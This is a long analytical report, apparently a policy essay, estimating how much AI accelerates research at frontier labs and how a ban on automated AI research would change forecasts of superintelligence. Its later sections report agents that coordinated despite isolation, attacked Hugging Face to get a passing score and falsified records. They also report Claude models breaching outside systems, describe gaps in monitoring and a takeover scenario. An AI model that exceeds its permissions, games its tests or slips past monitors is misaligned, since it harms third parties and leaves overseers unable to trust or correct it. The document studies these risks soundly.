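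Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines labour acceleration by speed rather than headcount. A fourfold acceleration means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast. Having four times as many staff would add less.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the formula to METR's result. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. They then have twice as many ideas ready to test, so the company has good reason to double its research compute too. The extra labour multiplies the pace by 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37, which together double it. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 percent of the gain and compute 45 percent. If AI and the compute added in response to it explain METR's 80 percent, AI's own share is 55 percent of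 that, or 44 percent of the whole acceleration.

Tadepalli has no measurement of Anthropic's research compute, so this argument rests on incentives. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead holds that growth in labour has accelerated and growth in compute has not. Anthropic may also have to take extra research chips from training runs or paying customers, in which case each additional batch costs more and the company will stop short of doubling. Tadepalli's answer, according to Barlark's AI-written summary *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), is that the cost of an extra unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI to be credited with 80 percent of the joint gain.

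A yearly record of research compute would settle much of the disagreement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report the allocation of compute, AI's share of research, and the oversight of AI agents.

Even if Tadepalli is right to credit AI with 44 percent, a ban might remove more than that. In the example, the company doubled its research compute because AI had doubled the supply of ideas. If the company lost the AI but kept using all the chips for research, research would run at 1.37 times its original pace. But with fewer ideas to test, the company might well move some of those chips to training or to serving customers, which would slow research further.

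### What a ban would remove today

This illustrative calculation treats AI's share as a simple fraction of the extra speed. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its old rate, an increase of 0.9. If AI causes 80 percent of that increase, a ban that ended all AI help would return Anthropic to 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 1.2 times the old rate. If AI causes half of it, the pace would fall to about 1.45 times the old rate. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the acceleration. The figures in brackets are the time Anthropic would then need to make the progress it now makes in twelve months.

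| Present pace (old rate = 1) | After a ban, if AI causes 80% of the excess | After a ban, if AI causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 (13 months) | 1.05 (13 months) |
| 1.4 | 1.1 (16 months) | 1.2 (14 months) |
| 1.9 | 1.2 (19 months) | 1.45 (16 months) |
| 2.9 | 1.4 (25 months) | 1.95 (18 months) |

On the central row, a two-year ban would set Anthropic back six to nine months if AI contributed no more in the second year than it does now. This modest delay could be larger at first because staff have reorganised their work around AI. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had not written any code in about five months.

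These figures apply to an assistance ban. An autonomy ban would have almost no effect on Anthropic's research today, since METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The effect of a delegation ban would fall somewhere between the two. It would let AI keep writing code for experiments that people design, which may account for much of the present gain.

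### What the companies count

The companies' own figures give more detail about this work, but they don't directly measure the pace of progress. For instance, the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic itself says.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, calculated what the eightfold rise would imply if the new code were as good as the old. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else. Under the simplest economic model, the researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. By Greenblatt's formula, 2.83 times the labour produces 1.77 times the progress. Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other research work, and the 2.83 figure hardly changed.

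The weak point in this estimate is the amount of code, which AI can inflate. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source programmers who were allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable task. Correcting for this would lower the estimated labour gain to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would otherwise never have bothered with, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5.

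Employees' own estimates are higher. The median estimate was fourfold in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, and by October informal polls in the company's chat system averaged twelvefold. In the experiment with open-source programmers, participants believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do and used much worse AI, but the result is still a reason to discount self-reports.

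Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless arrives at a boost to labour of about tenfold by another route. Cotra works at METR but not on the assessment. Overall progress comes from software and training compute together, so if training compute did not speed up, software progress must have sped up by more than the total did, perhaps 2.5- to 3-fold if the total doubled. If labour and research compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, which Cotra rounds to between four and nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on ten, with wide uncertainty. Tadepalli's account needs a much smaller boost to labour because it attributes part of the speed-up to research compute.

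Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, which Campbell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic separately measures how independently Claude works by tracking how often a coding session succeeds without correction. On the most open-ended problems, the rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded.

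The AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Choosing the goal is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge that knew how each session had ended preferred the suggestion from the best Claude model of November 2025 over the researcher's 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than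 Anthropic's researchers. The rise between models is more informative because both took the same test.

In one project, Claude agents also chose the experiments. The problem was whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between poor and perfect supervision a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

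OpenAI's position looks similar. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company expects overall progress to increase less than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because many other things could limit research. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

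### Why today's contribution sets no ceiling

AI's contribution is rising so fast that a figure from October 2026 will soon be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of AI models, the length of task they complete half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If the trend continued until November 2027, they would reach around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

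METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had AI, so this gain is on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed.

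Even a perfect measurement of what AI contributes today would be little evidence of what full automation would do. Suppose AI does three quarters of the research work instantly and people do the rest. Research labour is then at most four times as productive, and Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of 2.1. If people do only a twentieth, labour is at most 20 times as productive and the pace is 5.2. Once people do none of it, human work no longer limits productivity. Forethought's simulation starts at that point, with 900 times the labour, for which the formula gives a pace of 42. But the formula assumes σ = 1, and with a lower σ the gain would be far smaller.

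METR's result can rule out only the tightest of these limits. If software accounts for half of all progress and AI for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI has made software progress about 2.4 times as fast, whereas at σ = 0.5 no amount of labour could more than double its speed. Davidson similarly concludes that the strongest bottleneck views are wrong but that limits that take effect somewhat later remain plausible. But this reasoning depends on the disputed fact about compute. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic's research compute grew along with its labour, the company has not yet tested what happens when labour outgrows compute.

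*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before and is moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, but thinks it "could go either way". Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

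## Forecasts of the time to superintelligence without AI researchers

Forecasters rarely estimate how long superintelligence would take if people did all the research. The most detailed estimate, from April 2025, is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long humans alone would need for each step from automated coding to superintelligence, and then how much AI would shorten each step. The human-only estimates were made to calculate the AI-assisted timeline, but they are the relevant ones for a ban on automated research.

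### The human-only path in AI 2027

The forecast starts from a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A *superhuman AI researcher* also does the rest of AI research to that standard, including choosing the experiments. A *superintelligent AI researcher* outperforms the company's best researcher by twice as much as that researcher outperforms the median one. Superintelligence outperforms the best professionals by a comparable margin at every cognitive task.

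Kokotajlo and Lifland give these medians for human researchers, with 80 percent intervals:

- from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, 4 years (1.5 to 10), plus a separate 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder already qualifies
- from there to a superintelligent AI researcher, 19 years (2.3 to 380)
- from there to superintelligence, 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000).

The 4-year forecast comes from considering what the coder might lack. It may need only new training exercises, which engineers could build in about two years. But those exercises might take too much compute until algorithms improve, or the missing skill might require new science, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. In either case, the guess is about five years.

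The 19 years come from a formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that, at the 2025 pace of research, it takes about ten years to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to reach one as good as its best. Going from median to best therefore multiplies the total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so crossing it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, to 15 × 1.5², or about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15.

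The formula also explains why the interval is so wide. Their range for the five-year step is 1 to 25 years, which the formula turns into a range of 2.3 to almost 400 years for the next gap. They estimate the last gap the same way, guessing that it is about 1.5 times as large as the one before, but possibly as little as 0.3 or as much as 7.5 times. They think the million-year upper end is probably too high. Three professional forecasters, asked about the 19-year gap, gave a median of 11.5 years and an interval of 1.75 to 27 years.

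### How a century becomes a year

The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI doing research than with humans alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence.

At a multiplier of 5, four years of human work take 0.8 years. At 25 they take 0.16. The multiplier climbs from one to the other along the way, so the answer lies in between. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, from m₁ to m₂, a gap that would take people H years takes

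H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

For the first gap this gives 0.4 years. The 15 percent chance of no gap at all pulls the median down to the 0.3 years in the simulation. The formula reproduces the other two simulated medians:

| Gap | Human-only median | At the starting multiplier | At the final multiplier | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 0.8 years | 0.16 years | 0.3 years |
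| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 0.76 years | 0.08 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 0.38 years | 0.05 years | 0.16 years |

The column totals, 118 years without AI researchers and nine months with them, shouldn't be read as median total times, because medians of skewed distributions don't add up. Suppose each of two gaps is equally likely to take 1, 4 or 100 years, independently of the other. Each has a median of 4 years, but the median total is 101 years, because five of the nine combinations include at least one 100-year gap. Similarly, the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, thirteen months after the superhuman coder, although the three simulated medians sum to nine months. The 80 percent interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

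The multipliers are less certain than they look. To get 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine every researcher working 30 times as fast, with a thirtieth of the compute for each day of thought. Informal polls of researchers, adjusted downwards, suggest that researchers sped up this way would work at 22 percent efficiency, which gives a multiplier of about 7 (30 × 0.22). Kokotajlo and Lifland then triple that for the extra copies, multiply by 2.5 because every copy is as good as the best employee, and roughly halve it because copies share blind spots, which gives 26. They also tried listing the ways AI could help and multiplying their effects together. This gave 417, which they set aside mainly because it felt too high.

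The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 extend the results of a survey of eight friends at AI companies, which Davidson also cites against tight compute bottlenecks. The simulation also treats the multipliers as certain. If a shortage of experiments held the multiplier at 10, the 19-year gap would take about two years to close, and the 95-year gap would take almost ten.

### What growing compute does to the human path

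The human-only forecasts cover a narrower case than a ban would create. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the number of researchers fixed and allow no training run larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder, though a ban would limit neither. Their forecast also starts once the superhuman coder exists, and people under an assistance ban would first have to build it without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland also let the human researchers use AI to generate training data, which an assistance ban would forbid.

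Elsewhere, the forecast assumes that about half of current progress comes from training compute. If that is right and compute keeps growing at the recent rate, people would cross the first gap in about two years. The time saved gets larger later, because ideas become harder to find while new chips keep arriving.

A rough calculation with the forecast's middle values shows by how much. Let Q be the years of research done before a gap begins and t the years needed to cross it. Human research contributes ln(1 + t/Q) to progress. If compute adds as much each year as software did when Q was 10, it contributes t/10. The gap to a superintelligent researcher requires a total of 2 × ln 1.5, or 0.81, so

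ln(1 + t/Q) + t/10 = 0.81.

If the chips are fixed, the t/10 term drops out, Q is 15, and t is 19 years. If compute grows, researchers reach this gap sooner, with Q at about 13 and t at 5 years. The last column below assumes that compute grows about 1.6-fold a year, as *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts, instead of fivefold.

| Gap, with human researchers only | Fixed chips | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows 1.6-fold a year |
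|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 80 years | 8 years | 20 years |

These figures follow a single path, so they can be added, giving totals of roughly 100, 15 and 33 years. (This is also why the 80 differs from the forecast's 95.) Limits on chips and money mean that fivefold growth can't last fifteen years, so the last column is the better guide to the later gaps. The calculation treats gains from chips and software as interchangeable, and it relies on every guess in the original. Even so, allowing for growth in chips removes most of the 100 years.

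### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecast after eight months. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier forecast did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before then. It also accounts for growth in compute and the human workforce, and counts compute for experiments as an input to research.

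After coding, the model tracks *research taste*, which here includes both choosing and interpreting experiments. A loop counts as self-sustaining if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last when only taste improves, with no extra chips or coding. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. With Lifland's middle values in the new model, each takes 20 percent longer, and doublings get shorter in only 38 percent of simulations. In many of the other simulations, AI still becomes superintelligent but needs more chips to do so.

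Lifland, adjusting for what the model leaves out, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would do so within three. So the model's builders no longer thought that the software loop would probably produce superintelligence within a year.

Their dates moved a good deal during 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's year of takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.
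- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than they had expected.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's estimate was twofold, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and about twentyfold for full automation. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so points to spring 2028.

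The August version also simulates the training run needed before a better algorithm can help with research. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, for the reason Ord gives in his theory of generation times.

METR's report on Anthropic then made these forecasts out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the report implies AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. On 10 November, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

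The AI Futures Project moved its forecast three to five years later in one revision and years earlier in the next. These dates reflect informed opinion, and relying on any single one would be a mistake. The group's only much later date comes from *AI 2040*, which recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but does not estimate how long human researchers would need.

### Turning the speed-up off

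Forecasting the time to superintelligence under a ban requires running such a model with AI's contribution to research removed. The AI Futures Model contains a "human-only" trajectory. Until August, the AI Futures Project used it as a shortcut, assuming that current progress was about as fast as it would be without AI. The project then dropped the shortcut because this assumption was "increasingly false". The August update gives no date for superintelligence on this trajectory.

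The November update comes closer, with a simple extrapolation that leaves out any *further* speed-up from automation. It extends the recent growth in research taste in a straight line and reaches a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how it handles uncertainty. The full model, which includes the feedback loop from automation, gives February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7-fold speed-up. Part of the difference comes from the full model's higher starting level of taste, so the loop's extra acceleration accounts for less than seven months.

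The straight-line forecast still includes the help AI gives today. A crude correction is to multiply the time by 1.7. The eight to ten months from November 2026 would then become 14 to 17, and the superhuman researcher would arrive in early 2028. This may overcorrect, because the recent trend includes months when AI helped less. The correction also ignores the disruption to staff who no longer write their own code. A straight line through a short run of data is a weak basis for any date.

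Even if the correction is off by several years, it suggests that a ban would make the most difference after people build an AI that matches the best human researchers. They may be close to doing so, with or without much more AI help. From that point, AI 2027 has two simulated steps of 0.3 and 0.16 years, while the human-only calculation has 13 to 30 years. A ban would have to hold throughout those 13 to 30 years, while the leading companies owned systems that could replace their research staff.

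In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports runs in which, starting in January 2027, each improved model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help with AI research. The median delay is about two months for a superhuman AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait delays them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The company always works with AI that is one waiting period out of date, so the delay to the superhuman AI researcher is about as long as the wait, and the lag grows over later generations. These numbers can't be scaled up to a full ban, because older models keep helping with research during the wait.

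### METR's simpler model

It is easier to switch AI off in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, because the model has only eight parameters against the AI Futures Model's 33. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β).

Here L is the human workforce, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so research labour rises a hundredfold when f is 0.99. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never reaches 1. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to improve software as it gets better.

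In the median run of a model built by METR's Kwa, automation reaches 99 percent in late 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

All the published runs include AI research labour. But one can set f to zero in the growth equation, so that AI never helps, and still use the S-curve to estimate when AI could do 99 percent of the work. With the middle of each parameter range and METR's assumptions about hiring and chips, a complete ban on AI research labour delays that point by roughly ten months, from early 2033 to about the end of 2033.

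The delay is so short because labour has a low weight. In METR's ranges, labour has between 12 and 35 percent of the combined weight of labour and compute, with a middle value of about 21 percent (α ≈ 0.21). At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.6 times as fast, compared with 12.6 times under Greenblatt's formula, which has an exponent of 0.55. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 whether or not AI does any research.

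METR's later findings at Anthropic fit these weights badly. Taken at face value, they imply that software progress sped up 2.4-fold. With α at 0.21, that would require a 60-fold increase in research labour, or AI doing about 98 percent of the work, whereas Anthropic's figure for August was 26 percent. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because people also use AI for much of the remaining work, but the gap is large. Either the speed-up came largely from extra research compute, as Tadepalli argues, or labour matters more than the model assumes, in which case a ban would delay superintelligence by more than ten months.

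The model also stops before the stage where the loop should be strongest. Kwa deliberately left out complete automation and superhuman research taste, and offers the model as a guide to when AI matches human researchers rather than to what happens next. It therefore gives no figures to compare with the 19 and 95 years in the AI 2027 forecast.

### If only compute matters

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and gives research labour no weight at all, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. The model forecasts AI's time horizon with one proportion:

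future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a steady rate. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes fourteen months.

The paper applies this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

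As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude in training compute, time horizons rise with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, flattening somewhat at the top. This supports the assumed link between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test whether research labour matters, which a ban's effectiveness depends on.

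An appendix adds human researchers to the model but no AI researchers, so it is the closest thing to a forecast of human-led scaling. It gives labour two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Compute still has the larger effect, partly because larger training runs raise capability directly and partly because companies add chips much faster than they add people.

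Time horizons have grown faster than this forecast assumed. If they had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had reached 27 hours. At the recent pace, an AI that can do a month's work, about 167 hours, is less than a year away. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months now, such an AI would arrive in spring 2028.

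That fits poorly with a model in which only compute counts, but it doesn't show that AI researchers caused the speedup. Reasoning models, which people invented, also sped up the trend.

### Where the forecasts part ways

| Forecast | Does the loop decide how soon superintelligence comes? | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast (April 2025) | Yes: about a year with it, several decades or more without | Chips and staff stay fixed, and AI's research skill can rise far above the human range |
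| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025) | No | Research labour doesn't limit progress |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | In the fastest runs; in the others, growing compute does much of the work | Taste matters, but in the median run it improves too slowly to sustain the loop alone |
| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | It hardly matters before 99 percent automation; the model doesn't cover what follows | Labour has a small weight, and AI has no superhuman taste |

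All four forecasts include some limit from compute. They differ in how much more an AI researcher could learn from each experiment than a person does. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of an AI that can't help carry out experiments, which takes up half of researchers' time, but is far better at choosing them. If the chosen experiments are three times as valuable, progress is three times as fast, even if carrying them out is no faster. In this view, choosing experiments better acts like having more chips. They think there may be room for a thousandfold improvement over the best humans at this, because differences among researchers are large and show no sign of levelling off at the top.

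There is some evidence up to the human level, but none above it. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are for researchers better than any who have ever lived, and Kokotajlo and Lifland got them by asking eight people how much their best colleagues outperform the rest.

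## Whether the automated route is harder to control

Even a short delay could be worth having if AI-run research makes superintelligence harder to control. Control here means people can find out what a system is doing, correct it and, if necessary, switch it off. This is much easier if the system is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended. No developer can guarantee alignment today, whether humans or AIs do the research, so the question for a ban is whether automation makes misalignment more likely or harder to catch.

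### How automation could weaken oversight

Faster research leaves less time between one generation of models and the next. Chan and colleagues worry most about threats whose remedies depend on slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that institutions, too, would have no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

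Automated researchers would also write far more than people can read. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines ten thousand of them, each producing about a thousand words a second, or roughly a trillion words a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for forty hours a week would read about a hundred million words a day, averaged over the week. To follow all the research, they would need summaries that compress every ten thousand words into one. If the number of automated researchers grows with the world's computing capacity, at about 3.3-fold a year, that ratio reaches a million to one in four years.

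Ten thousand agents is a realistic number. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Most of what the agents write is routine and doesn't need to be read, but people do have to read the part that contains a problem. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

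If one record in ten thousand contained sabotage and staff picked their 50 a week at random, they would need more than two and a half years to have an even chance of seeing a single case. Reading the records that AI monitors flag works much better, but it makes human oversight only as good as those monitors. Lermen points out that alignment research has yet to produce a trustworthy AI overseer. Many monitors also depend on reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and AI researchers looking for efficiency might adopt designs that no longer reason in readable text.

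Human approval can then become a formality. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) compares it to a judge deciding on bail after a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that its even more capable successor is safe. This is a particular weakness of an autonomy ban, which requires only that a human make the decision.

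Companies also have a growing reason to remove the human. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Without the wait, a session could run up to five times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because people can supervise many sessions at once. Still, an autonomy ban might slow research more than the earlier example implies, in which a half-hour approval follows eight hours of AI work.

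People who stop doing research may also lose the skill to check it. Chan and colleagues raise this plausible concern, but there is little direct evidence for it. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company's admission that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes questioning staff on whether they understand the systems they are responsible for. It argues that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone makes a strong case that such review is adequate.

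The most serious worry is that an AI system doing research might have unintended goals and influence its successor's training, or the tests meant to reveal the successor's faults. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the problem and is more capable than the last. They argue that this could happen without an intelligence explosion if a company hands enough of the research to AI. The full cycle is a hypothesis, but there is better evidence that the tests are weak. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

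Lermen adds that automation favours capability research. A coding benchmark gives an AI researcher a score to improve, and on one well-known benchmark the best models went from about 20 percent in 2024 to over 85 percent by early 2026. There is no comparable score for honesty or for willingness to accept correction. If automation made capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, safety researchers would have done only 30 percent as much work by the time any given capability arrived as they would have without automation.

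### Why human-led research may end in the same place

Much of this applies to human researchers too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, explains why in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). Developers choose the data and the rewards, but nobody can read a model's goals from its trained weights, or adjust those weights by hand to give it better goals. This is true whether a person or an AI wrote the training code.

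The models that Scher and colleagues had in mind in 2025 came from human-led research, and those models already cheated on tasks and lied to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only when models are so capable that people could no longer recover from a failure.

Human-led progress can also bring surprises. Nobody can reliably predict how large a training run has to be before a dangerous ability appears. New ideas are just as hard to foresee. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

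A slower route doesn't guarantee smaller steps between models. If effective compute grows tenfold a year under human researchers who produce one model a year, each model has ten times the effective compute of the last. If AI researchers made ten years of that progress in one year and produced a new model every month, each step would be just under sevenfold. But if training still took three months, and new models therefore appeared only every three months, each step would be more than 300-fold. Testers have to judge each step all at once, and its size depends on how often new models appear as well as on the pace of research.

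MIRI's argument shows that a ban on automated research would not by itself make superintelligence safe, but not that the two routes are equally dangerous. Suppose that either route takes ten generations, and that each generation has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault that nobody finds. The chance of at least one such fault is 40 percent, whether the ten generations take one year or twenty. If people use the extra years to reduce the chance per generation to 2 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent. Scher and colleagues think the time is valuable, since they want a halt that could last for decades while researchers work on alignment. They also single out AI that can automate AI research as a possible trigger for rapid gains that nobody could control. They object to a narrow ban because it would leave the other route open.

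### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking exercises and had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A mistake in the test had made some exercises unsolvable, and the agents were looking for another way to get a passing score. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all minor.

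These agents were taking a test, not doing AI research, so a ban on automated research would not have stopped them. The attack supports MIRI's claim that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, and also Lermen's point about volume. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

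Anthropic's incidents were smaller. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and the company found a fourth case in August. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

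Anthropic at first treated these cases as something close to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it isn't enough on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

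Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, is more alarmed. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra writes that the attack feels more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In Cotra's scenario, agents first keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, then draw in newer and more capable models and gain control as the company hands over more of its work.

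That scenario is a forecast, and the agents in July were pursuing a passing score rather than lasting power. In the scenario, a ban would not prevent the first step, since agents can misbehave on any task, but it could hinder the later steps, which require a role in building the next model. A delegation ban would remove most of that role, while an autonomy ban would leave it largely intact.

### Whether an AI would want a better successor

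The loop might also stall because the AI refuses to continue it. The usual reason to fear superintelligence is that a more capable system with different goals could compete with people and win. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a human-level AI would have the same reason to fear its own successor.

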